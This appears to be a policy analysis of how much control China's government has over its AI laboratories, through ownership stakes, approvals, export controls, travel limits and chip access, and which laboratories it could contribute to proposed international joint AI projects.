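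Regulators had more success with companies the state did not own. Also in 2010, the planning agency summoned the main cooking oil producers three times and told them to freeze their prices for four months. They complied, although cooking oil was not among the few goods whose prices the agency could legally set.

Milhaupt and Zheng's most extreme case is Rizhao Steel, a private company in Shandong. The provincial government wanted to merge the local steel industry, and in 2009 a state-owned rival agreed to take 67% of the company despite fierce resistance from its owner, Du Shuanghua. But Du is also number 36 on their list of the people behind China's 100 largest private companies, which they based on a 2013 ranking. Either the ranking misclassified the company or the takeover did not go as planned, so the case is an uncertain precedent for taking over an AI laboratory.

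The two scholars mainly argue that companies "capture" the state, winning subsidies, loans and protection by helping leaders reach their goals. Influence then runs in both directions, and a company that the leadership needs can bargain. The scholars do not claim that the government has "unbridled control" over private firms, so the claim that Beijing can direct any laboratory goes well beyond their argument.

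### How far AI laboratories depend on official favour

Milhaupt and Zheng found that 95 of the founders or controllers of the 100 private companies belonged, or had once belonged, to bodies such as people's congresses, whose powers are largely symbolic. The same was true of eight of their counterparts at the ten largest internet companies. This shows that successful entrepreneurs have official ties, but they may have acquired them after they succeeded. Other studies the paper cites are more useful here because they find that politically connected companies borrow more easily than others.

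Chinese AI laboratories depend on the state more for permission than for money. Alibaba funds Qwen largely from its shopping business, and hedge-fund profits funded DeepSeek's growth. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and President Xi Jinping in February, after the company's V3 model was already well known. But both companies need official approval to offer a chatbot to the public, and DeepSeek also needs it to list in Shanghai. Laboratories depend on the state most when they want to launch a product, sell shares or buy foreign chips.

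### Special management shares and party committees

The internet regulator's 2017 rules on online news provide for special management shares in qualifying news services. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including the China Internet Investment Fund, bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that held licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The state investor appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang, who had worked for the internet regulator.

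The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Wu had a say in the subsidiary's strategy, investments and senior appointments, and could choose the head of its content safety committee. The newspaper also reported that a company under the same fund had just bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a unit in Alibaba's media business, to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser.

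A 1% investor with these rights has much more power than Zhuhai's fund has in Zhipu. But the state bought both stakes in media businesses, and there is no public evidence that it has used them to decide what Seed or Qwen trains. The registered operator of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot is a different company, Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun. TikTok says the ByteDance stake does not affect the group's business outside China.

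Party committees are far more common. Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions Communist Party organisations need for their activities, and the party's charter calls for a branch wherever there are at least three full members. Almost any sizeable laboratory will have one. Under the charter, the committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major questions, while in a private company it guides and supervises compliance with the law and promotes the company's "healthy development".

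ByteDance's experience in 2018 suggests that a regulator's order counts for more than a company's party committee. That April, the broadcasting regulator told ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised the next day for content that clashed with socialist values, and promised to strengthen party work and expand the team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance already had a party committee, but it had not prevented the problem. A committee gives officials a channel for information and informal requests, though outsiders can rarely see how a company uses its committee.

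### Approval to launch, merge or list

China regulated algorithms in three main steps, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023): rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, rules on synthetic media in 2022, and draft rules on generative AI in 2023. The final generative AI rules took effect that August. Under Article 17 of those rules, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until 31 August.

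These rules give the internet regulator strong control over products but very little over research. Article 2 exempts companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. DeepSeek could therefore train a model for its own use without registering it, and the regulator could not use the registration procedure to make DeepSeek train one.

Companies may also withdraw a feature before anyone orders them to. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some major platforms suspended human-like role-play agents in 2026 while they reviewed new compliance requirements.

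China has no general AI law. The Cybersecurity Law's new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening supervision, but creates no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft law.

Beijing gains more leverage from its power to approve deals. In July 2021 the competition regulator used the Anti-Monopoly Law to stop Tencent from merging two game-streaming companies, Huya and Douyu. Foreign takeovers can also face a national security review. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026) describes the clearest AI case, Manus, in detail. Manus developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus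 for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries stepped in within two weeks. In April 2026 the planning agency's security review office prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

Beijing stopped Manus's sale to an American company even though Manus had already left China. Founders now have much less reason to expect that moving to Singapore will put them beyond Chinese control. New State Council rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026, added another obstacle. 荣智慧 describes the rules as controlling where AI companies' staff and shares go, while export controls cover the technology.

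Listings give Beijing similar leverage. To list in Shanghai, a company needs the exchange's approval and the securities regulator's registration. A delay would hurt DeepSeek's investors as well as Liang, because it would prolong their reported lock-up.

### Data, travel and chips

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law. An intelligence agency could plausibly use this to demand a laboratory's user records, but it is a much less natural basis for ordering the laboratory to spend two years building a model with another organisation. The law is therefore weak support for the common claim that it lets Beijing command any company.

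A better-documented case involves data laws. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly against the internet regulator's advice. The regulator opened a cybersecurity review two days later and then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022, after Didi had left the New York exchange, the regulator fined it 8.026 billion yuan for breaking three laws on network security and data. It also fined the two top executives 1 million yuan each.

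Beijing can also keep people in the country. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving if the trip might harm national security or interests. The two main reports on AI researchers come from early 2025, and both rely on unnamed sources:

- The Wall Street Journal reported in February that officials were discouraging leaders of AI companies from visiting the United States and its allies. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. Liang had turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris.
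- The Information reported in March that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, and that High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, was holding some of their passports.

These reports are credible but do not establish a formal travel ban. A company might collect passports to protect its own secrets, or because it expects officials to want it to. The employee stays in China either way, but the company's motive matters for judging how much Beijing had to do to keep them there.

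Access to chips may be the most valuable thing officials can grant or withhold. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy the more powerful H200. Both reports cited unnamed sources. Together they suggest that a Chinese laboratory needs Beijing's consent even when Washington allows the sale.

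In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the authorities had also encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after its R1 model came out that January. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but could not complete a successful training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia for training, kept Huawei's chips for running the model, and missed its planned launch in May.

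If the report is right, officials could change what a private laboratory attempted without owning a stake in it, but the attempt failed and delayed a model that was widely awaited in China. DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed the episode, so Liang may have wanted a second supplier anyway.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports (商务部 2026). They cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The catalogue has a prohibited list and a restricted list, according to CSET's introduction to the previous version, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while restricted ones go through a review governed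 by other laws.

That review starts early, because under measures the two ministries issued in 2009, a company needs an official letter of intent before it may begin substantive negotiations to export a restricted technology. Beijing can therefore stop a deal before the foreign partner has seen terms.

荣智慧 lists the main thresholds in the draft. A large model's core technology becomes restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

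- Training used at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would reach the threshold after:

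10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) = about 167 trillion tokens

Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3 in 2025. Models that activate only a small part of their network will therefore often reach the limit on total parameters first. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed that limit, according to 荣智慧. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not exceed it but qualifies by its ranking. Rankings change from month to month and depend on the test, so officials have considerable room for judgement in applying this condition.

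Agents have separate thresholds. One covers systems in which at least 60 agents can work together at once, within set limits on speed and agreement. Another covers planning a task as a chain of at least 20 steps with high accuracy.

The outright export bans are narrower. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions bans on models trained on key sensitive national data and on agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Officials who classify data as "core" will therefore also decide which models cannot be exported.

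Open-source models get two kinds of relief from the export controls. Technology that is already public is outside the controls, so anyone can keep using the published weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company would get an automatic licence for models it releases in future, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson described this as basically immediate approval on filing. The table applies the ministry's explanation to a model on the restricted list, except in the last row.

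| What the company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Let foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a link to their own software | No export licence needed |
| Share weights that are already public | No export licence needed |
| Publish new weights | Automatic licence |
| Run the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Carry out joint research that uses foreign resources | Automatic licence |
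| Install unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Reviewed licence |
| Export a model trained on core national data | Prohibited |

According to Xinhua, the test for needing a licence is whether restricted technology leaves China. A French company can therefore send questions to an unpublished Moonshot model in Beijing without a licence, but Moonshot would need one to put that model in a French data centre. The ministry also promises easier exports for training programmes, technology sharing and writing common rules among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed.

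Since 16 October, when the list was not yet final, companies have had to register exports of the technologies on it, including transfers already begun but not finished. Registration applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. The last condition would clearly have covered the Manus sale.

The draft is milder than what officials had considered. In July Reuters reported that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Three months later the ministry left ordinary access alone, made publication easy and said it had listened to the main companies. The companies seem to have had some influence, as Milhaupt and Zheng's account of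 capture would predict, although officials may never have favoured the stricter option.

Beijing had also changed the same catalogue in August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. It added recommendation technology to the restricted list, so ByteDance needed a licence to sell TikTok's algorithm. This gave Beijing a veto that it could later waive or trade for something, and the sale stalled. In January 2026, after the two governments had negotiated terms, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American operations.

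Beijing cannot use export controls to order an export. If Moonshot does not want to share its weights with a foreign partner, an export licence does not require it to.

### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

The strongest evidence of Beijing's power over private technology companies comes from a campaign that began with Ant, the payments company Jack Ma founded within Alibaba. In October 2020, when Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in the world's largest share offering, Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

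| Date | Target | Action |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Ant | Suspended listing |
| April 2021 | Alibaba | Fine of 18.2 billion yuan for making merchants sell only on its sites |
| July 2021 | Didi | Cybersecurity review and removal from app stores |
| July 2021 | Tutoring companies | Ban on making a profit from teaching school subjects |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | Games companies | No licences for new games |
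| October 2021 | Meituan | Fine of 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct to Alibaba's |

Private ownership did not protect any of these companies. The regulator fined Alibaba 4% of its 2019 sales in China, and the company thanked the regulator. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. New Oriental, the best-known tutoring company, dismissed 60,000 people in 2021.

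The campaign was also costly for investors. Alibaba's share price in New York fell by about 80% between late October 2020 and late October 2022, though Covid lockdowns, new competitors and an American threat to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges also contributed. The market's reaction on 16 March 2022 is a better measure of the campaign's effect. Vice-Premier Liu He promised that day to finish the campaign soon and to support foreign listings, and the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology companies in Hong Kong, rose 22%. Liu also promised help for the property market and the wider economy, but investors had clearly been pricing in considerable political risk.

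Beijing spent the following years trying to repair the damage. Xi invited Ma to his meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025, and a law promoting the private economy took effect that May. The effort continued in August 2026, when the internet regulator published a plan to help platform and AI companies grow and compete abroad by 2030. The Trivium China Podcast discussed the plan that month.

The leadership accepted the costs for about a year and a half before deciding they were too high. It would probably think harder before treating AI laboratories the same way, since it has described AI as central to its competition with the United States.

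### Stopping work and producing it

Most of Beijing's successes involved stopping something. Regulators cancelled Ant's listing, closed a joke app and blocked the sale of Manus. An order to stop is easy to check, because officials can see whether an app has disappeared. If they order a director to build a better model, the director can assign the second-best team and report that research is difficult, and very few officials could tell that the company was holding back.

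Companies have also taken action at Beijing's request, which defenders of the strong view can cite. Cooking-oil producers held their prices, and in 2021 Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes while the campaign was under way. But prices and donations are easy to measure, too. Research effort is harder to judge because research can fail even when everyone tries, as DeepSeek's work with Huawei's chips did.

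The state has stronger powers in an emergency. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, governments can requisition equipment, buildings and other materials and call up adults for defence service. These powers apply only when the state decides to mobilise in response to a threat to its sovereignty, unity, territory or security. They would let officials take control of a data centre quickly, but they are a poor way to get original work from the people who use it.

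A more promising method in ordinary times is to reward a laboratory for joining work Beijing wants done and make the alternatives worse. For instance, Beijing could offer DeepSeek more imported chips and a quick stock market listing. This might work well on a company short of computing power, but it is closer to a bargain than an order, and a company with plenty of chips and cash could ask for a lot in return.

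### Can researchers leave?

Researchers can leave the company more easily than they can leave China. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employee can resign with 30 days' notice. A non-compete agreement can last at most two years, and the employer must pay compensation during that time. A researcher who disliked a state assignment could go to a university, wait out the agreement or join a company in another part of the industry.

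Travel limits partly answer this objection. Many of DeepSeek's people might not want to emigrate anyway. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Officials could also discourage other Chinese companies from hiring people who quit. That would keep a team available, but people who stay because they have nowhere else to go may not do their best work.

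Rizhao Steel is a weak precedent for the takeover of an AI laboratory because a new owner could run the same furnaces with different managers. If a laboratory's staff left, its weights and chips would stay behind and another team could keep an existing model running, but building its successor would be much harder.

### Officials with different aims

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies all shaped China's early AI rules, through public argument and bargaining between agencies. The same competing interests are visible in the export controls. The July 2026 Trivium China Podcast episode on Kimi K3 noted that Beijing has to weigh security risks against how well its models compete. Local governments may also object to central plans. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, would have strong reason to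 oppose one that moved the two companies' best researchers to Beijing.

The party appoints the ministers and mayors, so the usual argument is that these disagreements end once the top leaders decide. The Manus case partly supports this. Several ministries acted together within two weeks, but the formal ban took until April and the company did not announce the end of the deal until August. Blocking a single sale therefore took about eight months. A joint effort involving several laboratories would require many more decisions, and the top leaders could not follow all of them.

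### Why investors' trust matters

Leaders also have to consider the laboratories' investors and lenders. Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance all sought large sums from outside investors or banks in 2026. If Beijing took over one laboratory by force, investors in the others would worry that theirs could be next. Raising money would become more expensive just as the companies needed it for data centres.

State funds could replace some of this money, and the chip fund alone is large enough to support several start-ups for years. But Alibaba and Tencent together spent more than 280 billion yuan on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, excluding Alibaba's first quarter. If investors abandoned those companies, the state would have to provide a sum of that size every year.

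## Which laboratories could be put into a joint international project

Several researchers have proposed that governments develop advanced AI in a joint project, to which each country would commit laboratories, computing power and staff. If China joined, its central government would have to deliver the Chinese share, but it does not own most of the country's best laboratories.

### What a joint project would require of China

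People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that several governments fund together. The plans described this way vary widely. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, lists several ways the designs differ. The most important for China is whether the project would absorb existing AI development or run alongside it.

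*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most demanding version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most human work. One highly secure facility, in a neutral place such as Singapore, would have a world monopoly on developing advanced AI. Member states would require cloud companies to block any training run outside the facility that exceeded a set amount of computing. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Staff would sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar projects after they left. The paper names the United States and China as possible champions of the plan but does not address its political feasibility.

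*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, contains a draft treaty. Members would provide money, services or products, and would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and China could join only as a non-founding member. All the data centres would be in founding countries, and the project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build the models. China would therefore mainly contribute money and a promise to limit its own training, and no Chinese laboratory would have to move. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress whose details are probably wrong.

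*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) is the proposal that most directly involves handing over a Chinese laboratory. It would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading laboratory from each country, with OpenAI and DeepSeek as the example. Both governments would fund the joint laboratory, and each country would get its own version of a shared model. The proposal dates from April 2025, when DeepSeek still had no outside shareholders.

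Other plans need only money or equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a large computing cluster whose cost several countries would share. Its precedents include ITER, the experimental fusion reactor funded by China, the United States, Russia and four other members. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost of a European version at 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Alibaba and Tencent spent roughly that much on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, so China could easily pay for a share without involving a private laboratory. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) leaves China out because it is a plan for mid-sized economies to pool their resources.

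The limits on outside training also differ enormously. The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from 2025, uses 22 billion parameters at a time, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion = about 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations

This is nearly five times the MAGIC limit, but only about half a per cent of Forethought's. A model that used 100 billion parameters at a time would reach Forethought's limit only after training on about 1,670 trillion tokens, 46 times as many as Qwen3. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but companies rarely publish enough to calculate how much. Still, Chinese laboratories could probably have continued most of their work under Forethought's limit when it appeared, while MAGIC would have closed them.

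### What China has proposed

China's own proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The 29 countries were from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States was not among them.

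China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries use AI, through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Alongside the launch, China offered 5,000 training places to developing countries, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre.

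None of these plans involves handing over a laboratory. In July Xinhua described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that would not place "unnecessary" restrictions on its members' AI development, whereas MAGIC would depend on restricting that development. The closest any of the plans comes is joint research, which a state institute could do without a change of ownership.

Chinese officials and researchers tend to present the country's published models as a gift to the rest of the world. The economist Alicia García Herrero notes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* that President Xi Jinping urged the world in July to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's view that Qwen and DeepSeek are available worldwide without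 geopolitical conditions. A secret facility with a monopoly would be hard to reconcile with that position.

This is only weak evidence about what Beijing would accept in a negotiation, because no government has publicly offered China a place in a joint laboratory, and China did join ITER. But China has not proposed contributing DeepSeek to such a laboratory.

### The parts of a contribution

A government could commit some parts of a laboratory and be unable to commit others.

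| Part | What Beijing could deliver | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | State-linked stakes, such as about 17% of Zhipu and 5% of DeepSeek | Control of either company |
| Model weights | Those of state-run laboratories, and export approval for the rest | Private companies' unpublished weights, unless they agreed |
| Computing power | Data centres of state-owned companies and institutes | Private companies' chips, except in an emergency |
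| Staff | Employees of state bodies, and permission for others to travel | Willing work from private researchers |
| End to rival work | A ban on large training runs | An easy way for foreign partners to check it |

Shares are the least useful thing the state could contribute to a joint project. If the national AI fund gave the project its whole stake in DeepSeek, the project would own 0.39% of the company, which would let it ask to read the minutes but not control the company.

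Model weights are easy to copy, and a partner could test whether it had received the real ones by comparing the model's answers with those of the company's public service. Weights also lose value quickly. If a project received Moonshot's best model today, that model would be outdated within a year, unless the project also had people who could build the next one.

Beijing has plenty of computing power, including China Mobile's. Providing staff would be harder, particularly if the project were in Singapore, because Beijing would have to send abroad the researchers it has reportedly discouraged from travelling. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would also be weak in China unless Beijing lifted the two-year limit on them.

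Ending rival projects is one of the more realistic parts of a joint project, because Beijing is better at stopping work than at producing it. Beijing would still need a new rule, since the generative AI rules do not regulate training itself. The draft export controls could help, because one of their thresholds is 10²⁶ training calculations. Companies near that threshold will have to count their calculations, and officials could later use the same count to enforce a ban on training.

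### Four tests for each laboratory

Whether Beijing could contribute a particular laboratory depends on whether the government can lawfully order the move, whether the staff and their know-how would come too, who else has a claim on the laboratory, and whether it would add anything near the frontier.

None of the proposals applies questions like these to individual Chinese companies. The conclusions here are inferences from the evidence on ownership, law and performance, and new contracts or a new law could change them.

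| Class | Lawful order? | People and know-how? | Other claims | Near the frontier? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run laboratories | Yes | Mostly | Few, except at listed telecoms companies | No, except in some scientific work | Beijing could contribute them, but they would add little to a frontier project |
| Start-ups with local state money (Zhipu, StepFun) | No | Only if founders and staff agreed | Founders, other investors, several cities | Yes for Zhipu | Possible by agreement, with many parties to satisfy |
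| DeepSeek | No | Depends heavily on its founder | Its founder, and investors without votes | Yes | Possible if Liang Wenfeng agreed |
| Offshore-financed start-ups (Moonshot, MiniMax) | Only for some activities in China | Only if founders and staff agreed | Founders and foreign investors | Yes for Moonshot | A research contract is far easier than a transfer |
| Laboratories of large technology companies | No | Teams could come, but without the systems they rely on | The parent and its shareholders | Yes | Parents could lend staff or sell computing power; a full transfer is unlikely |

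No class passes all four tests. Beijing can order the laboratories that are furthest behind, and it would have to bargain for the others.

**State-run laboratories.** The Shanghai AI Laboratory belongs to the city, so the central government would have to work through Shanghai's officials. They would probably comply, since the party appoints them, though they might want the project's headquarters in return. Staff could still resign, but a joint project with more chips and famous colleagues could make state-run laboratories more attractive to researchers than they are now. The model teams at China Mobile and China Telecom are slightly harder to bring in because both companies have public shareholders, who could object if a team joined the project without compensation to the company.

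**Start-ups with local state money** would be harder to contribute to a joint project than their city funding suggests. The cities cannot outvote Zhipu's founders, and each would want to keep the local office it paid for. StepFun may be more exposed to pressure because it depends more on one city and has no public shareholders. If its state investors hold redemption rights, threatening to use them might persuade the founders to sign, but it would give the researchers no reason to stay.

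**DeepSeek** has the simplest ownership of the leading start-ups, because Liang casts almost all the votes. If he agreed to join, the other shareholders could not outvote him. Tencent, CATL and the other investors in his partnerships could still go to court, since Chinese partnership law lets limited partners sue a managing partner who harms their interests. If he refused, Beijing would have nobody else in the company to negotiate with.

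Liang reportedly cares above all about making his models more intelligent, so a project with far more computing power might appeal to him, but one that moved slowly for the sake of safety might not. Many of his staff have spent their whole careers in China, so I would expect more of them to join a project in Hangzhou than one in Singapore. The planned stock market listing would make an agreement harder, because public shareholders would also have a claim.

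**Offshore-financed start-ups.** Chinese officials can give orders to Moonshot's businesses and staff in China, but they cannot direct a Cayman Islands holding company to give up its shares in those businesses. ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the July 2026 round valued Moonshot at $35 billion, and that the company was already seeking more money at a $50 billion valuation and planning to list in Hong Kong. A promise to hand over the laboratory would make both plans very difficult. A research contract with the project would leave the offshore structure in place and bring in revenue.

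**Large technology companies.** Qwen has no outside shareholders of its own, so Alibaba's management could lend a team to a project without asking anyone to sell shares. Ending its own competing work would be much harder for the company, because Alibaba uses Qwen in its shopping, office and cloud products and would have to buy models from the project instead. I think Alibaba or Tencent might accept a limit on their largest training runs if it applied equally to all their competitors and they could keep adapting models for their own products.

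### How Zhipu could be contributed, step by step

Suppose that China has joined a project with the United States and promised Zhipu's laboratory. Zhipu would have to commit its people, models and computing power, and stop competing with the project. The most direct way is to move the laboratory into a new subsidiary and sell that to the project. The main steps would be:

1. **The governments agree.** A treaty binds China as a state, but it does not by itself transfer a company's property. China ratified the WAICO agreement less than four months after signing it, and that agreement committed no company to anything.
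2. **Washington lifts its restrictions.** Zhipu is on the US Entity List, so American members would need licences to send it controlled chips or technology. Removing a company from the list takes a unanimous vote by a committee of several US government departments.
3. **The founders and Beijing settle on a price.** At the price of its July share sale, Zhipu was worth about HK$750 billion, nearly all of it because of the laboratory. That is more than twice the three-year budget of the European project.
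4. **The board approves the sale.** The founders and executives would need at least one outside director's vote. Directors owe their duties to the company, which makes it risky to accept a low price because officials want one.
5. **The shareholders vote.** Hong Kong's rules require a vote on a disposal of this size.
6. **The staff move.** Each researcher would have to accept a new employer. Many hold an interest in Zhipu's shares, so the project would have to offer something comparable, which a public institute normally cannot.
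7. **Zhipu settles with cities and customers.** Tianjin would want to know what happens to a subsidiary with 950 million yuan of registered capital. Customers would need another supplier or a contract with the project.
8. **The laboratory hands over its models.** Weights, code and training data would go to the project. Moving unpublished weights abroad would need a Chinese licence, which Beijing could grant itself.
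9. **Zhipu stops its own frontier work.** It would promise not to train rival models. After that it might not have enough business left to keep its Hong Kong listing.

The shareholder vote shows how little the cities' stakes would settle. If the July share sale went through in full, the founders' group holds 28.6% of the votes and the identified state-linked funds hold 17.4%, or 46.0% together. Suppose the sale needs two thirds of the votes cast, as a merger would, and all other voters oppose it. It passes only if turnout is no higher than:

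46.0% ÷ ⅔ = 69%

The sale would fail if holders of more than 23% of the company voted against it. The exchange might also make the state-linked funds abstain if it decided they had a material interest in a sale to a government project. If all other voters opposed the sale, the founders could then win only if holders of no more than 43% of the shares voted.

The state-linked funds would probably support a sale at the market price, since they paid a small fraction of it. But any plan that required them to hand over shares would have to wait until their lock-up ends in January 2027.

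Beijing could press the founders, speed up approvals and raise much of the money, but it would still need the agreement of public shareholders, hundreds of researchers and the US government.

A research contract would be much simpler. Zhipu could train models for the project and keep its shares, staff and stock market listing, much as Forethought imagines for American companies. The board might be able to approve the contract on its own. The contract would count as a full contribution only if Zhipu also agreed to give up rival work, but shareholders would then have much the same reasons to object as they would to a sale.

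### If the weights are already public

China's leading laboratories publish many of their models. For example, ChinaTechNews reported that Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online on 27 July, so any country can download them without a treaty. A partner might therefore wonder what else these laboratories could contribute to a joint project.

This objection is largely right for existing models, but a project to build the next model still needs the team behind the earlier ones. Published weights do not include the training data, the record of failed experiments or the people who know why the successful ones worked. Free access to Qwen3.5 did not bring the Shanghai AI Laboratory level with Alibaba in general models.

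Publication does much more damage to the idea of a monopoly. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A limit on large training runs would not stop people from improving them either. Suppose a group continues to train a published model that uses 20 billion parameters at a time on another trillion tokens:

6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion = 1.2 × 10²³ calculations

That is about an eighth of the MAGIC limit. Members would have to restrict publishing new models as well as training them, and China has made publication part of its diplomacy.

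### Chips under American export rules

Another objection is that Chinese laboratories could not contribute their computing power because American rules cover many of their chips. These rules still apply to an advanced Nvidia chip after it is sold. A change of user within China counts as a transfer and can require a licence, so moving Alibaba's servers to a state institute elsewhere in Hangzhou could break American law.

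The problem is worse for illegally exported chips. A White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and repeated allegations that it had copied from leading competitors by collecting their models' answers. Moonshot had not responded to requests for comment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ChinaTechNews. The report does not describe the evidence for either accusation. US rules forbid people to use or service chips they know were exported illegally. If the accusation about the chips is true, American members of a joint project could not use or service them without Washington's permission. If the accusation of copying is true, an American laboratory might also claim that Moonshot was contributing something it had taken from its rivals.

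Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. US guidance from May 2025 warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence, but it did not ban ordinary rental. A laboratory that rents chips can give the project only the access its lease allows, and the chips' owner might prefer to deal with the project directly.

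A contribution is still possible. Chips do not have to move, because researchers can send work to them over a network, and the US government could license the arrangement if it belonged to the project. A project without the United States would have a harder time. Huawei's chips would not fully solve its problem, because US guidance issued the same month warned that using the company's Ascend chips could also break American rules. Companies that do business in the United States would have good reason to stay away.

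China's chips would also be a small part of a joint project with the United States. The *Blueprint* estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. If both countries contributed everything, China would supply:

15 ÷ (75 + 15) = one sixth

Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split the computing power for running models about equally. If the same percentages apply to that use, with 75 for the United States and 15 for China, each country would get 45. The United States would have to give China access to 30 of its 75 points, or 40% of its share. China would be receiving computing power, so its laboratories would matter for their researchers and methods. The proposal therefore depends more on whether the United States is willing to share than on the rules for moving Chinese chips.

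### Offering the weaker laboratories

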